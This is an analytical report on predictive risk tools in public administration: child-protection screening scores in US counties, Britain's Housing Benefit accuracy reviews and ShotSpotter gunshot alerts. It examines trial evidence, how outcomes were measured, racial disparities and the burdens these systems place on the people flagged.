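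This objection also applies to the evaluations. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a removal as a sign of severe maltreatment, though they acknowledge in a note that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased. They argue that changes over time are still informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed the error rate, but this supports the comparison of periods better than it supports the score.

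The county says less in its replies about the burden on families. An investigator visits the home, speaks to relatives and teachers, and may collect medical records. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey note that the implicit threat of losing a child can cause stress and distrust of institutions. They found health benefits in their study but did not measure stress or distrust.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' review describes seven discussion groups, with 35 participants, in which parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers raised similar concerns. They felt that risk models widened surveillance and made child protection more punitive, and some wanted the county to give the money to families instead. The county responded that the concerns "did not appear justified", and that participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps. That evidence answers the charge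 of discrimination, but it gives families who resent being watched no reason to object less.

*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article by an advocacy group hostile to these tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022, with no published findings.

### Would a score without a default do as well?

Allegheny County introduced the default and the risk score together, so the studies there can't fully separate their effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of a score alone in Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania. The trial randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For some of them, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records and remained free to decide.

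Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Supervisors therefore used the score to concentrate on high-risk children even without a default. This weakens the argument that high-risk children would go unnoticed without one, but it doesn't show that Allegheny's default is unnecessary, since a default might add to the effect.

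Evidence from a larger set of counties is more mixed. Eiermann compared more than a million investigations in 121 counties before and after agencies adopted risk tools. Staff used the tools during investigations, not to decide whether to open them. When the most common tool flagged a case, caseworkers reviewed the file in depth and a supervisor reviewed it independently, which is closer to mandatory review than to Allegheny's default.

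Confirmed maltreatment fell among black and Hispanic children and rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce the chance that investigators would confirm maltreatment again later, and their effects varied by county. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume they will get Allegheny's results, particularly where a tool provides a score without a default.

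## A Colorado trial: risk scores with no duty to investigate

One of Colorado's largest counties gave staff a risk score similar to Allegheny's, but with no default decision attached, and randomly selected which families it covered. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report the results in *Better Together?*.

In this county, teams of social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. Most teams have four to six members, including a supervisor. During the trial, someone read the allegation aloud, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It displayed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in some families, with the highest score shown most prominently, and nothing for the other families. The team then talked until everyone agreed.

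Like Allegheny's score, this one predicts a child's removal from home within two years. The predicted chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model relies mainly on the family's history with child protection and does not use the current allegation. Teams could already look up nearly all the information that the score summarised.

Managers encouraged teams to consult the risk score, but teams faced no penalty for ignoring it and did not have to investigate even when it was 20. State law still required an investigation of some allegations and prohibited one for complaints that didn't amount to abuse or neglect. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

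The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could compare families who always had a score with families who never did. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, studied a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Assignment there was random by team and day, so a family with several reports could end up in both groups.

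### Measuring harm with hospital records

To measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills used hospital and emergency room records from across the state. They counted six kinds of visit: urgent admissions, injuries, emergencies that proper routine care might have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, assault or self-harm, and maltreatment recorded by a doctor. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can lead to medical visits for untreated problems.

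To combine the six counts, the researchers put each on a common scale:

scaled count = (child's visits − average without the score) / standard deviation without the score.

The researchers averaged the six counts into a harm index and rescaled it so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The six counts have equal weight, so one visit of a rare kind, such as one for confirmed maltreatment, raises the index far more than one urgent admission. The researchers had registered the six counts in advance, but not how they would combine them. Several other combinations gave similar results.

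Some independent evidence supports using hospital data in this way. In *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*, Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues found that a child protection risk model's scores were strongly associated with maltreatment-related injuries but not with other medical visits. Still, much neglect never brings a child to hospital, and many injuries are accidents.

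### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Confirmed maltreatment visits per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

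The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the reductions was significant at the usual 5% level. The 29% reduction in injuries in the paper's abstract seems to describe only children first reported during the trial's first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer.

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, so the improvement didn't come from visiting more families.

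The most striking result, the fall in extreme harm, depends on very few children. The worst 1% is about 47 children, and the published shares imply that roughly 31 were in the group without the score and 16 in the group with it. These 47 children had index values from 2.6 to 29, so a small number of badly harmed children probably account for much of the average effect. The researchers had not registered the comparison of extreme harm in advance.

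Two checks make the overall result more credible. When teams tried to view a score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children fared about as well as those in the control group. Less urgent hospital visits, which are less likely to reflect maltreatment, did not fall, so families with a score don't seem to have avoided hospitals.

But errors in the randomisation weaken the result a little. The team running the tool accidentally overwrote the status of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and a later correction moved 80 others from the control group to the group with scores. If those 80 children had suffered no harm without the score, the reduction in the index would shrink to 0.04, with a p-value of 0.10. The trial was also too small to detect anything but a very large change in removals.

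Grimon and Mills compare the tool's cost, about $280,000 over two years, with an estimated saving of $1.25 million, based on about 20 fewer maltreated children at $62,500 each in public costs. Many of the children may already have been maltreated, which would make the saving smaller, but a quarter of it would still cover the tool's cost. The estimate is very uncertain because the figure of 20 comes from the same small group with extreme harm.

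### Black children with low scores

Among children with below-median scores, teams that didn't have the score investigated Black children far more often than others. In the main regression, the gap was 43 percentage points without the score and about 2 points with it, though the paper's text describes the first gap as 60 points. The researchers found no sign of more harm among low-scoring Black children when teams had the score, but they had too few cases to rule it out.

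Only 170 of the children, fewer than 4%, were recorded as Black. When they are split by score and trial group, the smallest group has just 23 children. Race was missing for 29% of all children, and the main analysis treats them as white. When the researchers added race information from hospital records, or used the full 1 to 20 scale as they had planned before the trial, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. For Black children at all scores, the gap in investigations narrowed by 13 points, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of about 34 points to an increase of 8.

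Gaps in the harm index also narrowed, by 55% to 82%, for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families. None of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this was due to a software error. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the score didn't widen most of these gaps, but much weaker evidence that it narrowed them.

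### How teams benefited without following the score

At each risk score, including high scores, teams investigated nearly the same share of children whether or not they could see the scores.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which developed the tools in both Colorado counties, had found that Douglas County staff were closing many reports with the highest scores and investigating many with the lowest. It then built a tool to help them. Judged by whether staff investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, the tool in the trial changed nothing and might look like a failure.

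But a high score isn't always a good reason to investigate. It reflects the family's past, while the law and the caller's present concern largely determine whether a visit is warranted. Social workers had also already investigated, within the previous year, 30% of the children who scored 20, so another visit might have added little.

When teams had the score, they chose different children to investigate among those with the same score. Among children whose reports were closed, the harm index was 0.06 lower when teams had the score, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Random assignment had made the two groups similar before the teams made their decisions, and the closed reports were not investigated at that point, so teams with the score were probably better at recognising which reports could safely be closed.

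Investigators' findings are consistent with this. They found injuries on 11% of the children that teams with the score sent them to see, compared with 6% for teams without it. Investigators didn't normally know the score, so they had no obvious reason to search harder in one group. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to pass over those with the worst recent hospital histories, but teams with the score did not, even though they couldn't see hospital records.

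Grimon and Mills think that the score drew the teams' attention to information the model lacked. The share of cases in which the teams' discussion notes included words about siblings and custody rose from 59% to 63%. The share with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. A team that sees a high score may ask whether the caller has described something new or only the earlier problems that produced the score. A list with a score for each child may also lead the team to consider a sibling whom the caller barely mentioned.

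These changes are small, and notes are an incomplete record of a conversation. Still, nearly all the reduction in harm came from harder cases, such as those with question marks or words like "unclear" in the notes. This fits the idea that the score freed time for thinking, but the researchers can't tell whether the number itself mattered or whether seeing any score would have prompted the same discussion.

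By contrast, supervisors in the Northampton County trial directed more services to the highest-scoring children. A voluntary score can therefore change decisions in more than one way.

### If the algorithm had decided alone

The law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a trial might have turned out. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams selected. They used the control group to compare these choices with the teams' decisions.

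| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, assuming the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
| Team closed | Reduce the child's harm by an assumed benefit, *R* | Use the child's actual outcome |

Nobody knows what an investigation would have done for the children in the bottom left cell. The researchers therefore tried many values of *R*, measured in standard deviations of the harm index. If *y* is a child's actual harm and *H* is the lowest possible value, meaning no relevant hospital visits, then

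estimated harm = max(*y* − *R*, *H*).

Teams investigated about 30% of children at every score, so if the algorithm selected 30% instead, the two would both select only about 9% of all children. The algorithm would add investigations for another 21% and drop them for 21%. If each added investigation reduced harm by 0.5, average harm would fall by about 0.1, twice the effect in the trial. But a child with no hospital visits can't have fewer, so the real reduction would be much smaller.

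With the minimum included and any *R* below 1, children did better under teams with the score than under the algorithm's best case, though the difference was within the margin of error. For comparison, the harm index of children whom the agency removed during the trial was about 0.5 higher than that of other children, so an *R* of 1 would be a very large benefit.

The assumption about dropped investigations favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably benefited from a visit. However, the calculation assumes that every added investigation has the same effect until it reaches the minimum. If investigations help badly harmed children much more than others, the algorithm could do better than the estimate, because badly harmed children more often have high scores.

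The exercise also tests only this algorithm, which uses no information from the current call, so a child with no history could get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A model that used the allegation might do better. The researchers imagined a rule for investigating, with perfect foresight, the 30% of children who later suffered most. This rule did better than teams with the score only if *R* was above 0.5.

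Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, are more favourable to the algorithm. They studied a similar tool in a large western county and concluded that decisions based on its predictions would have been better on average than those of staff. But they judged decisions by how well those decisions predicted removal, which the developers had trained the model to predict, so hospital records are a fairer test.

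Estimating who would be investigated requires fewer assumptions, because it doesn't depend on *R*. Using the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm in those groups more than teams with the score already had.

### Would a mandatory threshold have helped?

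The second exercise leaves the teams' decisions in place but adds an investigation for every child above a certain score. This rule affects only high-scoring children whose reports the team would have closed, so the researchers looked at what later happened to those children.

Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the team closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 above average if the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above average if it had. A threshold for mandatory follow-up would therefore have reached many badly harmed children if teams were working without scores, but few if they already had them.

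This can happen even if the number of investigations doesn't change. Suppose 100 children score 20, ten of them will suffer serious harm, and the team investigates 30 of the 100.

| | At-risk children the team investigates | At-risk children it leaves out | Extra investigations under the rule | Extra investigations per at-risk child reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team without the score | 3 | 7 | 70 | 10 |
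| Team with the score | 8 | 2 | 70 | 35 |

The rule adds 70 investigations in both cases, but the team with the score has already found most of the children the rule was meant to catch.

This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two groups at a score of 20 has a p-value of 0.07. Only 1,320 children scored 16 to 20, so teams probably closed the reports of around a hundred children with a score of 20 in each group.

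The exercise also uses later harm to measure how much an investigation could help, but the children most likely to be harmed are not always those an investigation would help most. A visit might not prevent a serious injury, and it might help a neglected child who would never have gone to hospital. In Allegheny County, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries, so extra investigations can do good even where staff have a risk score.

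If a score of 20 always led to an investigation, teams might also stop discussing those families and lose the benefit of the discussion. If the county couldn't afford more investigators, each added visit would replace one to a family with a lower score.

Haim and Vaithianathan nevertheless suggest that high-scoring reports be investigated by default unless staff override this. In the county they studied, a voluntary score had modest effects that faded over time. It reduced investigations of low-risk children but didn't increase investigations of high-risk ones. Their evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because the score was available only in morning sessions, and they couldn't reliably tell morning from afternoon sessions before the tool arrived. Their suggestion is compatible with the Colorado results, because a default can help more where staff ignore the score than where they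 already use it well.

### Which conditions may have mattered

The Colorado teams had several advantages that a lone reviewer of software flags often lacks. The workers knew that the model left out the current allegation, so they had a clear reason to use their own judgment. In Allegheny County, by contrast, some caseworkers were mistaken about which facts the score included. The Colorado workers' training also included examples in which the score alone would lead to the wrong decision. The teams heard the allegation before they saw the score, so they could form their own view first.

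Deciding as a group may also have helped, since one member can question another's reading of the score. The researchers found somewhat larger benefits in larger teams, but the difference could be due to chance. Teams made every decision, so the trial can't show what one person would have done with the same score.

Time to talk probably mattered too, since the benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. About a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, long enough to compare a family's history with a new allegation.

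It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered the trial in its first three quarters, but not for those who entered in the last quarter. This may be only because the researchers had less time to observe the last group's hospital visits. The effects that Haim and Vaithianathan measured faded even as teams consulted the tool more often, so a score may stop improving decisions even if teams keep using it.

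## Housing Benefit in Britain: full reviews of high-risk claims

Housing Benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils in Britain run it with money from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Claimants must tell their council when their circumstances change, for example when they earn more or a partner moves in, but many don't. In 2020 DWP estimated that inaccurate payments cost £1.3 billion a year, out of £20.8 billion spent on the benefit.

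It responded with the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, in which software ranks claims by risk and councils review the ones at the top. A high-scoring claim normally leads straight to a letter asking the claimant for information, without a caseworker first judging whether the flag is plausible. The scheme is therefore a form of mandatory follow-up, though councils may skip some claims. In the American counties, by contrast, staff could often close a high-scoring report before anyone visited the family.

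### What the score predicts

DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), the guidance circular that launched the scheme, explains how DWP selects claims for review. Each month DWP scores every live claim on the probability that the claimant's circumstances have changed. For 2020 to 2021 it marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims nationally and sent each council the ones in its area.

According to DWP's *Appendix A*, the scheme's official questions and answers, the model uses the size of the award, the type of tenancy, the claimant's age, gender and capital, and who else lives in the home. It also uses whether the claimant lives in supported accommodation, which combines housing with care or supervision.

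A review is meant to find unreported changes, but the model predicts changes whether or not they are reported. For example, claims for supported accommodation score highly because they are two to three times as likely to end and the awards are large. If the housing provider tells the council as soon as a resident leaves, though, a review will find nothing new. The model also does not account for the council's recent work, so a claim can stay on the list the month after a caseworker has checked it.

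### What councils have to do

DWP first defined a full case review as claimants supplying all their current details and evidence again, much as they did when they had to reapply every year. Its later definition requires more of the council, which must consider everything on file and any newer information it can find, as well as seek evidence from the claimant. Councils can do this by post, by phone, online or in person.

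DWP paid £21.43 per review, enough for 57 minutes of work. Councils in the pilot had reported an average of 24 minutes, and DWP added time for complex cases, appeals and debt collection.

The reviews were less compulsory at first than the 2020 circular suggested. DWP paused the scheme because of the pandemic, then relaunched it in October 2020 for councils that agreed to take part (DWP, *A9/2020*, 2020). DWP's *A5/2022* (2022) records that 267 councils joined in the first year and 239 in the second. From April 2022, DWP assumed that every council would participate unless it had an exceptional reason, such as a cyber-attack, and warned that it might take back money from councils that did too few reviews. DWP's *A8/2025 Housing Benefit operational information, performance support and engagement* (2025) still lists the reviews as a "mandated" activity.

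Councils had some discretion over which claims to review. They could skip a claim they had fully reviewed in the past 12 months and move down the list. They could also skip supported accommodation claims if they had reliable arrangements for learning about changes, although DWP recommended regular checks on a small sample. Birmingham, however, fully reviewed 14,000 supported accommodation claims in 2024 to 2025, or 15% of all its Housing Benefit claims, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Housing Benefit* (2026).

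DWP monitored how many reviews each council did, not whether it had reviewed each marked claim. A council could therefore spare a particular claimant, but then had to review someone else to meet its target.

### One claim from letter to termination

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, describes how the process worked for one claimant, Mrs C, in *London Borough of Waltham Forest (24 005 267)* (2024).

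| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2022 | Mrs C's claim came up for review, and the council gave her a month to complete a short online form |
| 6 June | The council had received no form and suspended her benefit |
| 8 June | The council wrote again, allowing another month |
| 13 July | The council ended the claim and told her she could appeal |
| 16 October | Her daughter, Ms B, asked to act for her and disputed the decision |
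| December | The council restored the benefit from 6 June and paid the landlord about £5,000 |

Mrs C had evidently still been entitled to the benefit. Her daughter said the suspension added to rent arrears that contributed to her mother's eviction. The Ombudsman found no fault, because the council had sent a reminder, explained the right of appeal and restored the benefit within two months of the challenge. The council apologised for asking Ms B for evidence in several separate requests.

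When the claim came up for review again in August 2023, the council wrote to Ms B instead of Mrs C. Ms B returned the form on 21 September, the council confirmed the next day that everything was in order, and payments never stopped. Mrs C's earlier failure to reply therefore seems to have been due more to difficulty with the form than to any lack of entitlement.

The Ombudsman's decision describes the selection as random, which contradicts DWP's circulars. Other councils have been clearer. Redditch Borough Council tells claimants in *Housing Benefit Accuracy Review* that a risk model identified the cases, and Runnymede Borough Council explains the national list of 400,000 in *Housing Benefit Accuracy*. Claimants who think they were selected at random have no reason to ask what information the model used or whether it was right.

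A case in Wandsworth, also in London, had worse consequences, though its connection to the scheme is uncertain. In 2021 the council asked a single mother of three for proof of income and more than a year's worth of calculations for her Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. When she did not supply them, the council ended her Housing Benefit. Her rent arrears grew to more than £20,000.

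According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024), her lawyers argued that the council had no right to demand this information, because receiving Universal Credit automatically entitled her to full Housing Benefit. The council conceded after seeing the draft legal claim and paid her more than £19,000. The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* reports that she had twice received eviction notices while her young child was in intensive care.

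Her lawyers suspected that the algorithm had triggered the review, but DWP told the newspaper it could not verify this. It added that councils carry out the reviews and decide what people are entitled to. Waltham Forest had defended its second review by saying that DWP made it mandatory. Both accounts are accurate, but together they leave a claimant with no obvious person to ask whether a particular review was worth doing.

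### When no reply counts as a success

DWP told councils they could count a review as successful if the claimant ignored requests for information and the council then suspended and ended the claim. Councils were to record this as a decrease in benefit. The system has codes for an increase, a decrease, no change and an unknown outcome, but none for a claimant who did not reply. The outcome code alone would not distinguish Mrs C from someone whose undeclared wages the council had discovered.

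Some claimants who don't reply are no longer entitled to the benefit. A tenant who has moved out or found a well-paid job may see no point in replying. Others don't reply because they were ill, couldn't use the form or never received the letter. An outcome code that covers both groups can't show how many people lost benefit they were entitled to.

It also affects how DWP assesses councils. Its Award Accuracy Indicator compares the reductions a council makes with those the model expects:

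indicator = value of reductions achieved / value of reductions expected.

When a claim ends, the whole award counts as a reduction. Suppose a claimant receives £120 a week. If she replies and the council finds that she should get £100, the reduction is £20, but if she doesn't reply and loses the claim, it is £120. Increases do not count, because DWP considers unreported reductions much more common and valuable, and wanted a simple measure. There is no evidence that councils end claims to improve their scores, but they get no credit under the indicator for making an extra phone call that might keep a claim open.

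A flag leads to the loss of Housing Benefit unless the claimant acts, whereas in Allegheny County a supervisor had to act to stop a high score from leading to an investigation. The caseworker may never see any evidence of whether the flag was right, so being alert to automation bias would not help much. Requiring staff to reach the claimant before ending the claim would probably help more.

### Two thirds in the pilot, one third in use

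Before launching the scheme, DWP ran a pilot with 16 councils in 2019. Reviews changed the award in 64% of high-risk claims and 22% of medium-risk ones. DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and that councils would gain most by reviewing the high-risk claims.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, later obtained data on three years of use. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that only about one in three reviewed claimants was receiving the wrong amount, and that £4.4 million was spent on pointless checks. The group's longer account, *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, reports that 34% of reviews changed a payment, compared with 68% in the pilot.

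The longer account also shows that the headline figure of 200,000 understates the number of people reviewed without any change, which was almost 380,000. The 200,000 is roughly how far that number exceeded what the pilot had led people to expect. If 380,000 is 66% of all reviews, councils did about 576,000. If 68% of those had led to a change, as in the pilot, about 184,000 would have led to none, which is about 196,000 fewer than the actual number.

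The £4.4 million appears to cover only this excess, since it would pay for about 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each. All 380,000 reviews would have cost about £8.1 million. However, the group's statement that hundreds of thousands of innocent people face these reviews every year is too strong, because 380,000 over three years is about 127,000 a year.

The recorded 34% may overstate what reviews discovered. Big Brother Watch reports that thousands of people had their benefit suspended or ended because they did not respond in time. If 6,000 claims ended this way, they would account for about one percentage point of the 34, and 60,000 would account for ten.

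Changes unrelated to the review count too. When a claimant moves to Universal Credit during a review, the Housing Benefit claim may end, and DWP tells councils to assume that the review caused the change "regardless of reasons". DWP argues that any other approach would add complexity. That may be reasonable, but it credits the model with changes that would have happened without a review.

Several things could explain why the hit rate fell by half. Councils may have found the longest-standing errors first, leaving fewer for later years. The list also stayed at 400,000 while the number of claims shrank, so it had to include lower-ranked claims. Councils that skipped recently reviewed claims had to go even further down the list. If every reviewed claim was either high-risk or medium-risk, and each group had the same hit rate as in the pilot, an overall hit rate of 34% would mean that only about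 29% of the reviewed claims were high-risk.

### What "wrongly flagged" means

Many reports described the people whose payments did not change as wrongly flagged. They are false positives in the sense that the review found no change to make, but their number does not show that the model's probabilities were wrong. If it gave each of 100 claimants a 34% chance of a change, 66 reviews without one would match its prediction. DWP chose to review people at that level of probability.

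The phrase is more misleading when it implies that the software flagged people for suspected fraud. DWP told councils in 2022 that the model selects claims with a likelihood of a change, "not of an overpayment occurring". A review can find that someone has been getting too little, which councils record as an increase. The third of reviewed claims that The Independent described as "not found to be legitimate" would include claims from pensioners whose benefit went up.

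Even so, claimants have some reason to feel under suspicion. Councils log each review as fraud and error detection, and Big Brother Watch notes that a large gap between what someone declared and what the council finds could lead to a fraud investigation. Claimants must also complete the same form by the same deadline whether or not anyone suspects them.

### Compared with random reviews

Whether the model is useful depends on how its 34% hit rate compares with how often councils would find changes if they chose claims at random.

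| Hit rate of random reviews (hypothetical) | Extra changes found per 100 reviews by using the model | Cost per change found at random | Cost per change found with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | £143 | £63 |
| 30% | 4 | £71 | £63 |

In the first case, the model more than doubles the number of changes found, but in the second, DWP would find almost as many by choosing claims at random.

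The pilot's results cover high-risk and medium-risk claims but no random group. Reviews of high-risk claims led to a change almost three times as often as reviews of medium-risk claims, which suggests that the score did help identify claims that needed a change. But medium-risk claims may differ considerably from the average claim, and the comparison dates from before the high-risk hit rate halved.

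The estimated losses don't show how many claims were wrong either. DWP's figure of £1.3 billion is about 6% of spending, which could mean that 6% of claimants were entitled to nothing or that 30% received a fifth too much. A separate programme of accuracy checks could provide a better answer. DWP's *Housing Benefit Review local authority good practice guide*, since withdrawn, says that a DWP team visited every council each year and checked a sample of claims against council records and by visiting claimants. DWP could compare the share of those claims that needed correcting with the results of the full case reviews, after allowing for differences between the two teams' methods.

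In 2019, before the scheme began, councils reviewed self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for more than 12 months. This simpler rule led to a changed award in 75% of reviews, a higher share than the model achieved in its pilot. The rule wouldn't work for everyone, because it relies on self-employed earnings varying a lot, but a model should have to outperform both chance and simple rules like this one.

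Random reviews would also help explain who gets flagged. Big Brother Watch found that working-age men were most affected by the reviews in the councils with the most claimants. It accepts that they may have posed the highest risk. If random reviews found unreported changes just as often among women, higher risk would not explain the pattern.

DWP may have been content with a hit rate of one in three because reviews are cheap compared with the errors they uncover. The pilot found an average overpayment of £1,362. If this is the average for claims where the council found a change, 100 reviews with 34 changes would uncover about £46,000 in overpayments for £2,143 in fees. DWP analysed the first year's savings, allowing for underpayments, and concluded that the scheme had delivered as intended.

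However, councils don't recover every overpayment, and ending a claim because the claimant didn't reply may save money only until the claimant gets the benefit back. The £21.43 also leaves out the burden on claimants, such as spending two hours finding bank statements or falling behind on rent during a suspension.

### Reviewing every claim of one kind

The scheme no longer relies on the score to choose whom to review. Lewes and Eastbourne Councils' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* explains that DWP asked for reviews in 2025 to 2026 of all pension-age claims without Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. By the end of 2025, councils could choose whether to use the risk file, according to DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 12/2025 lite* (2025).

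DWP's *A2/2026* (2026) sets similar rules for 2026 to 2027. Councils must review all standard pension-age claims, except those from people who receive only the savings part of Pension Credit. In a standard claim, the council works out the award from the claimant's income and capital. DWP still sends the scores but lets councils use local knowledge to decide whom to review first. Working-age claims are disappearing. DWP's *Housing Benefit adjudication circulars 2026* (2026) includes a June circular on closing working-age Housing Benefit.

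DWP has set aside about £10.3 million, enough for some 342,000 reviews at a fee of £30.13 each. The fee includes £2.68 for sending every claimant the result, even when nothing has changed, and for keeping public information up to date.

For pensioners the process can be as strict as before. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns that the council will suspend a claim if the claimant does not complete the review within a month. It also says that being selected does not mean the council suspects the claimant of hiding a change.

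Reviewing everyone in the group spreads the burden more widely, but it could finally show how good the model is. If councils complete the reviews, DWP will have a score and an outcome for low-risk as well as high-risk pensioners. It could then compare the highest-scoring 10% with the whole group. But councils would need to record non-responses separately, and the result would apply only to pensioners, whose circumstances may change less often than those of working-age claimants.

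### The larger programme in Universal Credit

DWP also reviews Universal Credit, which it runs itself, through its Targeted Case Review programme. According to Stevens's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a DWP unit uses automation and data matching to identify claims, and reviewers then ask claimants for evidence. The programme's budget rose from £28 million in 2022–23 to £286 million in 2024–25. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024), a minister said about 815,000 reviews were expected to be completed by the end of 2024.

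In this programme's reviews up to March 2023, 32% of awards were wrong. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, noted that this was similar to the rate in DWP's random samples. DWP had deliberately started with lower-risk claims, so this early result is not a fair test of its ability to find the riskiest ones. It does show that, at least in Universal Credit, a hit rate of about a third can be no better than random.

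Claimants face some of the same difficulties as in Housing Benefit. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP demands documents with little explanation, and one man described the "psychological strain" this caused him. Stevens also warns that DWP needs a legal ground to revise a past decision. He cites claimants who won tribunal challenges to a similar earlier exercise.

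DWP has planned a safeguard against automation bias that the Housing Benefit scheme seems to lack. As it prepared to use machine learning to choose claims, it told a parliamentary committee that a person would make each decision and that the cases they saw would include false positives. Reviewers who know that some of the claims are sound have a reason to read the evidence before assuming something is wrong.

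## Gunshot alerts: sending police to each detection

ShotSpotter uses a network of outdoor microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. About 170 American cities use it. Its alerts point to a place, not a person, unlike benefit flags or the camera systems some schools use to spot guns. A wrong alert can affect anyone nearby when officers arrive, and it can delay help for people waiting for those officers elsewhere.

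### From a bang to a police car

When several sensors pick up a loud bang, an algorithm checks whether it resembles a gunshot. The system estimates the location from the time and direction at which the sound reached each sensor. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that sells the system, then listens to the recording and either rejects it or sends an alert to the police. According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the review should take less than a minute, and most sounds never become alerts.

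The employee's job is to confirm or change the software's classification, so they start from its answer, as the students in Skitka's simulator did. They also can't see the street, so if a firework sounds just like a pistol, they have no evidence to contradict the software.

The company's contract with New York also gave it a reason to publish doubtful sounds. It had to score at least 90% on this measure:

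performance = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly rejected).

False alerts count as published alerts, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly rejected five, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if fireworks had caused all of them. There is no evidence that the company published extra alerts to raise its score, but the contract penalised only missed gunfire.

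After an alert is published, police usually have to respond. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, describes the rules in Durham, North Carolina, and Columbus, Ohio.

| City | Response to an alert |
|---|---|
| Chicago (until 2024) | Immediate dispatch at Priority 1, the level for threats to life |
| New York | Officers went to all 940 alerts in June 2023 |
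| Durham (2023 pilot) | Priority 2, the same as an emergency call about gunshots, with two cars |
| Columbus | Priority 2, raised to Priority 1 if a caller also reports that someone has been shot |

These policies make follow-up mandatory but differ in how urgently officers must respond. Officers also do different things on arrival. In some short-staffed departments, they only glance around for victims or people running away. Other departments search thoroughly for shell casings and leave cards for possible witnesses, and some also use ballistic databases to link casings to other crimes. Chicago told its officers to search within 25 metres of the reported location.

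### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. They recorded a probable gun crime for 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. They coded 70.5% of recorded outcomes as "other police service".

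New York's auditors used a broader definition, counting an alert as confirmed if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or received an emergency call reporting a shooting. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 (13%). They classed 47 (5%) as unfounded, meaning that something other than gunfire, such as firecrackers, had made the noise. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed.

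VerBruggen collects results from other cities, which vary widely.

| City | What counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2020–21 | Probable gun crime | 9–11% |
| New York, eight months in 2022–23 | Any of the evidence listed above | 8–20% |
| Indianapolis, 2022 pilot of two brands | Evidence recovered | 8% |
| Houston, 2020–21 | Offence report | about 20% |
| Winston-Salem, from August 2021 | Distinct evidence of gunfire | 43% |

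The company objects that the Chicago report relied on incomplete data, a limitation the inspector general acknowledged. New York's police department also objected to measuring performance by confirmed shootings, partly because its records include only what officers learned at the scene. Detectives may confirm a shooting later, but the department doesn't track how often they do.
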